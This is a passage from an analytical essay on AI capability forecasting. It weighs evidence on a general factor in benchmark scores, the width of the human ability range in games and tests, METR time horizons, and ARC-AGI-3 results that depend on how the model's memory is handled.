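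The earlier decline is better supported. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes this to real specialisation, reasoning that release dates can't explain much of the difference between models released within a few months of each other. But the second period lasted a year and included models as different as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Correlations are higher when the test-takers differ more, so some of the decline may have occurred because the third group was less varied. He doesn't test whether the decline is larger than chance would produce. When he added models one at a time without dropping the old ones, the share on the original four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

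Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what remained of the scores. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, such as knowledge at the expense of programming. This doesn't follow, because when five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general score, the remainders for each model must sum to roughly zero. A model that is above its general level on one benchmark must therefore be below it on others, which alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

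Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). So there may well be groups of related skills beneath the general factor, as there are in people.

### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Newer and larger AI models do better on almost every test, so scores on different tests can be correlated even if no single general ability lies behind them. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better. Foot size doesn't affect reading, but older children have bigger feet and have spent more years at school.

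This alone can produce a very strong general factor. Suppose researchers test models from four successive years, and the average score in both mathematics and law rises from 10 to 25, 40 and 55. Within each year, models typically differ from the average by 5 points, but those that are better at mathematics are no better at law. If the researchers pool all four years, the correlation between mathematics and law is 0.92. With four such benchmarks, the first component would account for 94% of the variance, even though scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated within each year.

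Several researchers have therefore removed the effect of size or date. They estimate the typical score for a model of a given size or date, subtract it from the actual score, and analyse what is left.

| Study | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
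| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general factor shrinks each time but doesn't disappear. Among models of similar size or date, those that are better at one thing still tend to be better at others. How much the factor shrinks is uncertain. Zhu estimates a fall of 14.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per reasoning setting, the fall was 24.1 points.

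Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion produced by the size of the AI models. When he included size in his statistical model, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%, when he left size out and converted the scores with the same S-shaped curve. The curve therefore seems to have split the factor, not the allowance for size. Size also explained only about 47% of the differences between AI models on the original factor, so it can't fully account for that factor.

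His three factors are still interesting because scores on them rise at different model sizes. As models grow, they first get better at simple counting and reading tables, then at tasks such as recognising sarcasm. Only the largest models are good at keeping track of objects through a long series of swaps. If that is right, skills can all depend on model size and still appear one after another, much as Liu and colleagues found during pretraining.

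People who accept the argument from pretraining have a good reply to this objection. They claim that larger and newer models are better at everything, so subtracting the effect of size and date removes the improvement they predicted. This adjustment is like comparing children of the same age, which psychologists do to find out why one ten-year-old reads better than another. To find out whether children learn to read and count at around the same time, they would look at how children change as they get older. Forecasting AI likewise depends on how models improve from one generation to the next, so the unadjusted scores are the right ones to use.

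The reply is right that skills have risen together and that this isn't an error in the data. But it doesn't establish why they rose together, and forecasts depend on the reason.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work. A company might have one team collecting legal documents, another writing mathematics problems and a third building practice environments for programming. If every team makes progress each year, benchmark scores look roughly the same as in the deep world.

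The correlations that remain after adjusting for date don't settle whether there is a single general ability either. A developer with more money can hire better teams for every subject, so its models would outscore their contemporaries in all of them even without a single underlying ability. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming and agentic tasks didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

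The difference matters most for skills that nobody is working on, which improve anyway in the deep world but stay behind in the contingent world until a developer decides they are worth the expense. Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish the two worlds very well, because developers know what the benchmarks measure and often train for those skills. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't practised and checking whether the scores follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contain.

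The transfer experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control what changes. Their results suggest something between the two worlds, since gains often spread, but mainly to subjects that pretraining had already covered.

### What this does for the premise

The premise that one ability underlies AI test scores is a good approximation for the skills that benchmarks measure. Studies with different models, tests and methods all find a large common factor, and a single number usually predicts most of a model's performance on a test it hasn't taken. Anyone who claims that AI skills develop independently has to explain why those predictions work so well.

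The evidence for a single cause is much weaker, but the argument doesn't need one where training data are plentiful, because AI performance in professions that share many small units of knowledge will improve together anyway. Whether there is a single cause matters a great deal for skills that text barely records. Hardly any benchmarks test those skills, and a strong common factor among written tests gives little reason to expect them to improve as quickly.

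Even the measured skills can share a common factor and still improve at different rates. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, although part of that difference arises because MMLU scores were already closer to the ceiling. A common factor also doesn't show that skills reach human level together, since even perfectly correlated skills can reach it years apart.

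## How narrow the human range is

Even if every skill improved with one underlying ability, AI could take decades to go from the level of a weak adult to that of the best human. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will take less time, because they believe the human range is narrow compared with how much AI improves in a year.

### The case for a narrow range

Yudkowsky bases his case on the shared design of human brains and the small genetic differences between them. Human brains are also fairly similar in size. In a sample of 46 adult men that Scott Alexander cites on his blog, Slate Star Codex, the largest brain had 1.4 times the volume of the smallest.

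In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people at abilities with a natural unit and a true zero, such as running speed. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. There is no obvious reason the ratio couldn't be a hundred, so its small size suggests that people are much alike. A factor of three would be negligible on a scale that runs from a virus to a planet-sized machine.

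Wechsler's comparison leaves out the very best performers, who are much rarer than one in a thousand. It also works only for abilities with natural units, and legal skill has no such unit.

When researchers measure what people produce, the differences are often larger. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as those in the least productive group, which was also the largest. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Programmers may also differ tenfold, though people dispute that figure. Most of these people were above average in their field, so the full human range should be wider.

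Both sets of figures can be right, because small advantages can multiply. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of four capacities, such as choosing problems, calculating, persisting and writing. Someone twice as good at each will produce 16 times as much. But an AI that improved at each by 20% a year would double all four, and so cross that sixteenfold range, in just under four years.

Practice can also make people with similar brains differ widely in skill. A chess champion has decades more practice than a beginner, so the range in chess skill reflects years of study as well as any difference in talent.

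### Decades of progress in games

Games offer a more direct test, since people and programs can play each other. In October 2020 AI Impacts published several histories of how long programs took to go from beginner level to top human level.

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
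| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program, probably the first that could play a complete game, had a rating of around 800, which is typical of a beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating then or since. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. The best rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and by about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, so improvement didn't speed up much once programs had passed the best humans. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no source.

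*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates beginner-level play by Go programs to before 1987 and top human level to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Progress between those dates was very uneven, with most of the range taking decades and the last part perhaps a year. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) describes AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 as the first time a program beat a professional without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

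The draughts and StarCraft dates are less certain. In 1956 Arthur Samuel's draughts program appeared on television and could apparently beat novices. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the end of the range to 1994 because the program Chinook drew six games that year with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and Chinook never beat him.

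For StarCraft, a fast-moving war game, Korzekwa (2020) gives the gap as about 21 years, with a start date based on private conversations with programmers. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who had finished around 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar may not yet have matched the very best players. Scientific American reports that critics thought its matches against professionals were unfair, and Korzekwa notes that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

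Programmers built each of these systems for one game. The histories are therefore evidence about how wide the human range is in each game, but they can't show whether a general learner's skills reach human level at the same time.

Other tasks took less time. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs that classify ImageNet pictures went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson and its predecessors took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player. This progress covers only the top of the human range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

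The old game programs may also have improved slowly because of how they worked. A commenter under Alexander's essay pointed out that early chess programs looked at every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions, so looking one move further ahead for each player takes roughly 400 times as much work. If computing power doubled every two years, a 400-fold increase would take about 17 years. Real programs skipped many bad lines, but each further move still multiplied the work. Strong human players look at far fewer moves because they recognise which ones are worth considering.

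A program that learns to recognise good moves can progress much faster. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, started with random moves and became superhuman within hours by playing against itself. If general pretraining is more like AlphaZero than like the old chess programs, the histories overstate how long AI will take to cross the range in other skills. But it took sixty years of research to learn how to build such a program. Counting only the training time would be fair if AI already had the right learning method for every skill.

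### Grace's rocket cars

The games show that AI can take a long time to cross the human range, even though human brains are nearly identical. Grace's explanation, often called the mutational-load argument, is that people may differ mostly in how many small faults they carry.

Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow rocket car has a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can mend in an afternoon. An inventor who has just built a car that does two miles an hour still has to invent the rocket car, which Grace puts at something like two centuries of work, so the inventor would be wrong to conclude that the new car will soon be as fast as the best in the yard.

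Genetics gives a reason to expect many slightly broken brains. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes some of the old ones because their carriers have fewer children. The number of faults settles where the two balance. In the simplest textbook model,

average number of faults per person = U / s

where U is the number of new faults per person in each generation and s is the fraction by which each fault reduces the number of surviving children. If U is 1 and s is 1%, the average person carries 100 faults. Chance makes the number vary, with a standard deviation of 10, so about 95% of people carry between 80 and 120.

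Neither U nor s depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would vary by the same amount whether the next improvement in design took a week or a thousand years, so the variation isn't evidence about how quickly engineers can improve AI. Grace allows that it would be some evidence if the harm from a typical mutation matched the difficulty of a typical design improvement.

Grace also mentions that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago without quickly reaching the level of a living one. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is the part that matters. Grace agreed and said her point was that two brains can look alike and still differ in what matters.

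The same reader suggested that computers might quickly become better versions of one design. Grace thought it would be strange for a field that had received so much effort to have a good design but only broken examples of it. That seemed reasonable in 2015, but it's less convincing now because experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that a little training can bring out abilities a model already has, which resembles mending a fuel tank. AI could move quickly through part of the human range this way, but such repairs stop helping once the model works as well as its design allows.

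Grace's argument shows that similar brains don't imply a quick crossing. It doesn't show that the crossing will be slow.

### Alexander's other explanations

Alexander thought Grace's explanation left too much out, because human variation still seemed tiny to him compared with the difference between a mouse and an ordinary person. He considered several other explanations for why programs had taken decades to cross the human range.

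One explanation is that human brains aren't built for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a building game. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks that does a few sums a second. A bad chess player may likewise be using a tiny part of a powerful brain, while a champion uses much more of theirs. The human range could then be very wide in chess but narrow in anything the brain does naturally.

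Alexander rejected this explanation because of driving, which uses abilities that brains evolved for, such as recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers. But driving is only one example, and the explanation may still be right about chess and mental arithmetic.

Another explanation is that each skill has many parts. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person and never gets lost, but it may respond badly when an animal runs onto an icy road. Its average ability falls within the human range even if none of its separate abilities does. Alexander accepted that this happens, but found it surprising that the average lands in such a small range so often.

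A slow passage through the human range is less surprising if the component abilities reach human level at very different times. Suppose driving needs ten abilities, and cars surpass people in one of them every three years. The last would come 27 years after the first, and for most of that time cars would be better than people in some ways and worse in others. This explanation remains plausible, and it applies equally to a language model that knows more case law than any lawyer but loses track of a long negotiation.

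The explanation Alexander liked best is that the human range really is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimp's score and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein's. Harmful mutations could produce a range this wide because the best human brains are far enough above any other animal's to leave a lot of room for worse ones.

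He said this seemed to fit all the data, but found it shocking. It also leaves some worry about takeoff, because if evolution got from chimps to Einstein in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the right design exists. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

The explanation is difficult to test because the scores are invented. Alexander tried the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. Alexander didn't know whether to compare these values by subtraction or division. The step from chimp to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimp by subtraction (5 points against 2), but smaller by division (a factor of 3 against 5).

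### No scale with equal steps

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. He asks for an interval scale, on which each step stands for the same amount of whatever the scale measures. Celsius is one, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Most test scores only rank people. If Lewis scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics and someone else scores 4, he is probably better, but he isn't 50% better.

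Chess ratings, known as Elo ratings, are among the best measures available because they have a definite meaning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 rating points means 10 to 1 odds of winning, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. There are two natural ways to measure the distance between players. One is to count rating points. The other, which Lewis also describes, is to give each player a strength, where doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against anyone.

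The choice greatly affects how wide the human range looks. A beginner might be rated 800, while the highest human rating is 2882 and the best program of 2020 was rated 3558. In rating points, the human range covers 75% of the distance from the beginner to the program. In strength, it covers only 2%, because the top human is about 160,000 times as strong as the beginner and the program is nearly 8 million times as strong. A line drawn by strength would therefore look like Yudkowsky's, with the beginner and the top human almost touching.

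The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem because, as Lewis points out, the size of each step depends on the index's S-shaped curve. On the standard curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data just as well and give different steps. If every benchmark may have its own shape of curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

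METR's time horizon has a true zero and natural units, minutes, but Lewis thinks treating it as a direct measure of ability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so equal steps in ability may correspond to doublings of the time horizon. The upgrade would then amount to about 1.3 doublings.

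Lewis calls his conclusion "a counsel of despair", but some claims about the human range hold even if he is right. Suppose AI matches a weak adult in 2030 and the best human in 2035. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes where both people fall on it but not the dates, because each date depends only on whether AI is better or worse than a particular person. Lewis's argument therefore undermines the claim that the human range is a small part of all possible intelligence, but not the claim that AI took 49 years to cross the range in chess.

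The toy model assumes that AI will gain 15 points a year and so cross a 30-point range in two years. This forecast is safe only if the steps near the top of the range are as easy as the earlier ones, and nobody can tell that from the scale alone.

### Narrow by which measure

Three measures of width avoid or reduce this problem: how much the designs differ, how many years of progress it takes to cross the human range, and how much more computing power crossing it takes.

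The human range in chess is narrow when measured by differences in brain design. A beginner and a champion have the same kind of brain, and the beginner may even become the champion without any change to that design. But the range was very wide when measured by the years AI took to cross it.

The human range in chess was also wide in terms of computing power. The old chess programs had no training run, so the nearest equivalent to training compute is the computing power they used to choose moves. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts in 1984 with a program rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. By 2005, Shredder 9 had surpassed human players on a 1200 MHz processor. Clock speed rose 300-fold over only the upper part of the human range.

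Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement in chess programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares older and newer versions of the program Stockfish and attributes 30–50% of the gain in rating to computing power and 50–70% to better algorithms. Those versions were all superhuman, and the proportions may have been different for weaker programs. Still, programmers evidently had to make large changes to the design of their programs to achieve gains that people achieve with no change to the design of their brains.

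A participant in the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's diagram noted that the best language models and the second-rate ones also have much the same architecture and training, and differ by tweaks. He likened Meta's Llama 4 to the village idiot and OpenAI's GPT-5 to Einstein. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim about design, but a company with the weaker model may need a lot of time, research and computing power to build the stronger one.

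### What Yudkowsky conceded

The 2025 discussion began when a user on X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

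Some readers were puzzled because they thought the chart was about how much room there is above Einstein. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant the time AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

Five years is far less time than the crossings took in chess, Go and draughts. But it's still several times too long for the pretraining argument, which works only if AI crosses the human range in a year or less. The fast takeoff that Yudkowsky described in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson would take even less time, "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

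The 7% figure depends on measuring the journey in years. If developers tripled the computing power they used for training every year (the illustrative rate used earlier), it would grow 243-fold over the five years between the village idiot and Einstein. Those five years would then account for more than 99% of the increase in computing power from the beginning of AI to Einstein's level.

The original diagram still stands on several readings. A slow crossing of the human range doesn't count against it if it shows only how much room there is above the best humans, or if it shows differences in brain design. Someone who expects a different kind of AI, or who thinks language models slowed down because they imitate people, can also say that the diagram hasn't really been tested yet.

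Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-4o and o1 suggests another reading, in which AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024. The crossing would then have started much later than most people think and could still be short. One participant pointed out that the best language models barely reasoned before December 2024, and that about eight months later two of them reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. But even with a 2024 start, the crossing has already taken more than two years in any skill where AI still trails the best humans, so it can no longer take only weeks.

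### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky also said in his reply that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won. The bet was with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff. In late 2021 they each estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's final figure was 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%.

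In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the human contestants, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said it hadn't used a narrow method designed for this task. A commenter under Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

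No money was at stake. Christiano proposed to settle the bet in "epistemic credit", based on the ratio of the probabilities they had given to what happened:

credit to Yudkowsky = log₂(16% / 8%) = 1 bit

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92% / 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit means someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought this might be too large a change, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

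The result is some evidence that AI can cross the top of the human range quickly. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also said that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine and there was almost no earlier trend to compare it with. The result also covers only part of the human range in mathematics. An AI had reached silver-medal level in July 2024, a year before the gold, and any Olympiad medallist is already far above a weak ordinary adult.

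## Whether human level lies at the same point in every skill

Even if AI crosses the human range quickly in every skill, it will reach human level in all of them together only if those ranges begin at about the same level of underlying ability. Results from two tests taken by both people and AI models suggest that they don't. On ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, ordinary people working online scored 77%, and science and engineering graduates scored 98%. On GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice science questions, people who had or were working towards a PhD in another subject scored 22%, which is less than they could expect from guessing. Many AI models have scored higher on the science questions than on the puzzles.

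### People and models on the same scales

In August 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on an index like the ECI. To place them on a single scale, its researchers first had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. A single scale can't show that people are ahead of the models on puzzles and behind them on science.

The Lab then gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one, so a test-taker could be strong in one and weak in another. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights for how much each ability counts. An S-shaped curve like the ECI's, with an allowance for guessing, converts the test-taker's weighted total minus the difficulty into an expected score.

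Suppose a person has an ability of 2 in puzzles and −1 in science, and an AI model has −1 in puzzles and 2 in science. A benchmark of difficulty 1 gives puzzles a weight of 0.9 and science a weight of 0.1. The person's total is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, which is 0.7 above the difficulty and gives a score of 67%. The model's total is −0.7, which gives a score of 15%. On a benchmark with the same difficulty but the opposite weights, the person scores 15% and the model 67%.

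The human test-takers were nine groups, which the Lab calls tiers. They include average people, skilled generalists, experts in the relevant field, top performers, and committees that pool their answers. The Lab estimated when the best AI model passes each tier, assuming that AI keeps improving at its recent rate:

| Skill | Skilled generalist | Expert in the field | Highest tier mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
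| Scientific knowledge | by 2023 | by 2023 | by 2023 |
| Long tasks on a computer | about August 2026 | not stated | mid-2027 (committee of experts) |
| Abstract puzzles | about August 2026 | spring 2027 | mid-2028 (top performer) |

AI therefore passes the experts in scientific knowledge about four years before it passes them in abstract puzzles. In the toy model, ability grows by 15 points a year, so four years equals 60 points, twice the gap between programming and law in the invented case with a long crossing window.

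AI passes through the upper tiers of each skill quickly. In long computer tasks, it takes less than a year to go from the level of a skilled generalist to that of a committee of experts. In puzzles, it takes just under two years to go from a skilled generalist to a top performer. These figures leave out the lower part of the human range, but they still suggest that the range is fairly narrow in each skill and begins at very different levels in different skills.

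(The fourth ability covers older question-and-answer tests. Humans appear to lead there, but only because nobody has run those tests on the newest models, so the Lab made no forecast for it.)

### How solid the four-year gap is

The early date for science partly reflects how little any one person can know. On WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make dangerous weapons, experts answered 43% of the chemistry questions correctly, while the best model answered 81%. A chemist who has spent twenty years on polymers has probably forgotten most of the chemistry of nerve agents. The Lab says the result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. If the tests had involved designing and running experiments, AI would presumably have passed the experts later, and the gap would be smaller.

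The late date for puzzles is less certain than it looks, because the Lab's list of human scores has none from experts on the three puzzle benchmarks that best define this ability. The researchers assumed that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and the model estimated the rest from other tests. A direct comparison with average people gives an earlier date. Average people score 60% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. The list also has no human scores for the three benchmarks that best define long computer tasks.

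Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so missing data is a problem throughout. At first, repeated runs of the statistical model produced different versions of the four abilities. The results became consistent only after the researchers added the ordering of human tiers and an expectation that each new AI model improves on the last one in its family.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the people differently. In those runs, AI is about to pass every human tier in long computer tasks but hasn't yet matched the average person in puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the exact dates deserve little trust. In both, though, AI reaches human level in science years before it does in puzzles.

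The Lab also tested its statistical models on scores it had held back, and a model with four abilities predicted them far better than a model with one. A single number describes AI models fairly well when researchers compare them only with each other, as the factor studies did, but it does much worse once people are included.

### The same hour of work in different fields

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also compares AI with people, because METR measures length by the time a skilled human needs. METR estimates it with this formula:

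chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how much harder long tasks are for the model than short ones. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a one-hour time horizon would succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied this method to benchmarks in several fields. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. When a model had to use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, its time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter.

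Suppose the time horizon is 100 minutes in programming and one minute in computer use. Going from one minute to 100 takes about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, computer use will reach 100 minutes about 27 months after programming did. If the gap is fortyfold, the delay is 21 months. METR put computer use about two years behind programming.

Inaccurate mouse clicks might explain the lag. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, reports that 75% of the failures examined involved them. A model might know which button it needed and still miss it. But METR notes that misclicks may not explain the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models can read the contents of a web page as text.

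Driving was improving more slowly. METR, using a different method, found that the performance of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a skill a hundredfold behind programming would need eleven years to reach programming's current level, and programming will have improved much further by then.

The comparison also gives some support to the argument from pretraining. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was improving about as fast as programming, so it would probably stay about two years behind. That delay is short by historical standards. By AI Impacts' dates, programs reached top human level in Go eleven years after they reached it in chess. General pretraining may have reduced the spread between skills from decades to a few years, at least for skills that people use on a computer.

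The spread between skills is probably larger in real work than in METR's data. Benchmarks are nearly always easy to run and score, so reinforcement learning can readily improve performance on them. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the data. Computer use was the only field with short time horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether lagging skills usually catch up.

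METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, according to the FAQ for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If time horizons double every four months, a tenfold difference between two tasks means a delay of 13 months, and a thousandfold difference means a delay of more than three years. METR can no longer measure the longest time horizons very well, and since May 2026 it has warned that its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours.

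### A late skill that arrived quickly

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. There are no instructions, words or numbers. The games rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects still exist when hidden and that some things move with a purpose.

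The Foundation says that humans can solve every game. This is true in the sense that, for each game, someone with no special training solved it at the first attempt, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed. Many games had six or more successful players, and a successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

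The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

score for a level = (actions by a typical successful human / actions by the AI)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Extra credit for beating the human is small and capped. Later levels count for more than early ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

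Three years after AI overtook experts at recalling science, it was still very bad at learning simple games. It then closed most of the gap with the human standard in about six months. It is unclear when AI entered the human range, because the standard is based on people who succeeded. A weak adult might fail most of the games, so the July score of 30.2% could already have been within the range.

### What had been missing

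All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With this harness, a model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps its reasoning |
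|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Preserving Astra's memory helped it far more than increasing its reasoning effort. On the second harness, which kept its memory intact, Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning effort than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort on the second harness, it also used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

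The effect isn't unique to Astra, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% by OpenAI's own measurement. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general settings open to every customer are fair, as long as the company clearly reports them and the cost.

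This is close to the case in the toy model where legal work is held back by a lack of long-term memory. The ability was largely there already, and the score jumped when someone supplied the missing part. So two skills can reach human level at different times for reasons that have little to do with pretraining.

Developers may also have worked on this skill deliberately. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so the company may have trained the model for similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this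 pattern fits training on similar games. If he's right, part of the rapid rise reflects Anthropic's choice of what to work on.

The results do support the premise that the human range is narrow, because in each game AI seems to go from failure to roughly human performance with little in between. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI to need many more actions than a person even in games it solved. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports the same pattern for SARBLOH, an AI agent that can write its own search programs. In one run, SARBLOH cleared 143 of 183 levels in the public games, and on those levels it typically needed 23% fewer actions than the human standard. It had difficulty making sense of what it saw, but planning was easy after that.

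### Why entry points differ

How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could play draughts well but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was that animals have been under evolutionary pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is very recent. An ordinary person therefore has an extremely refined system for walking through a crowded kitchen, but nothing comparable for long division.

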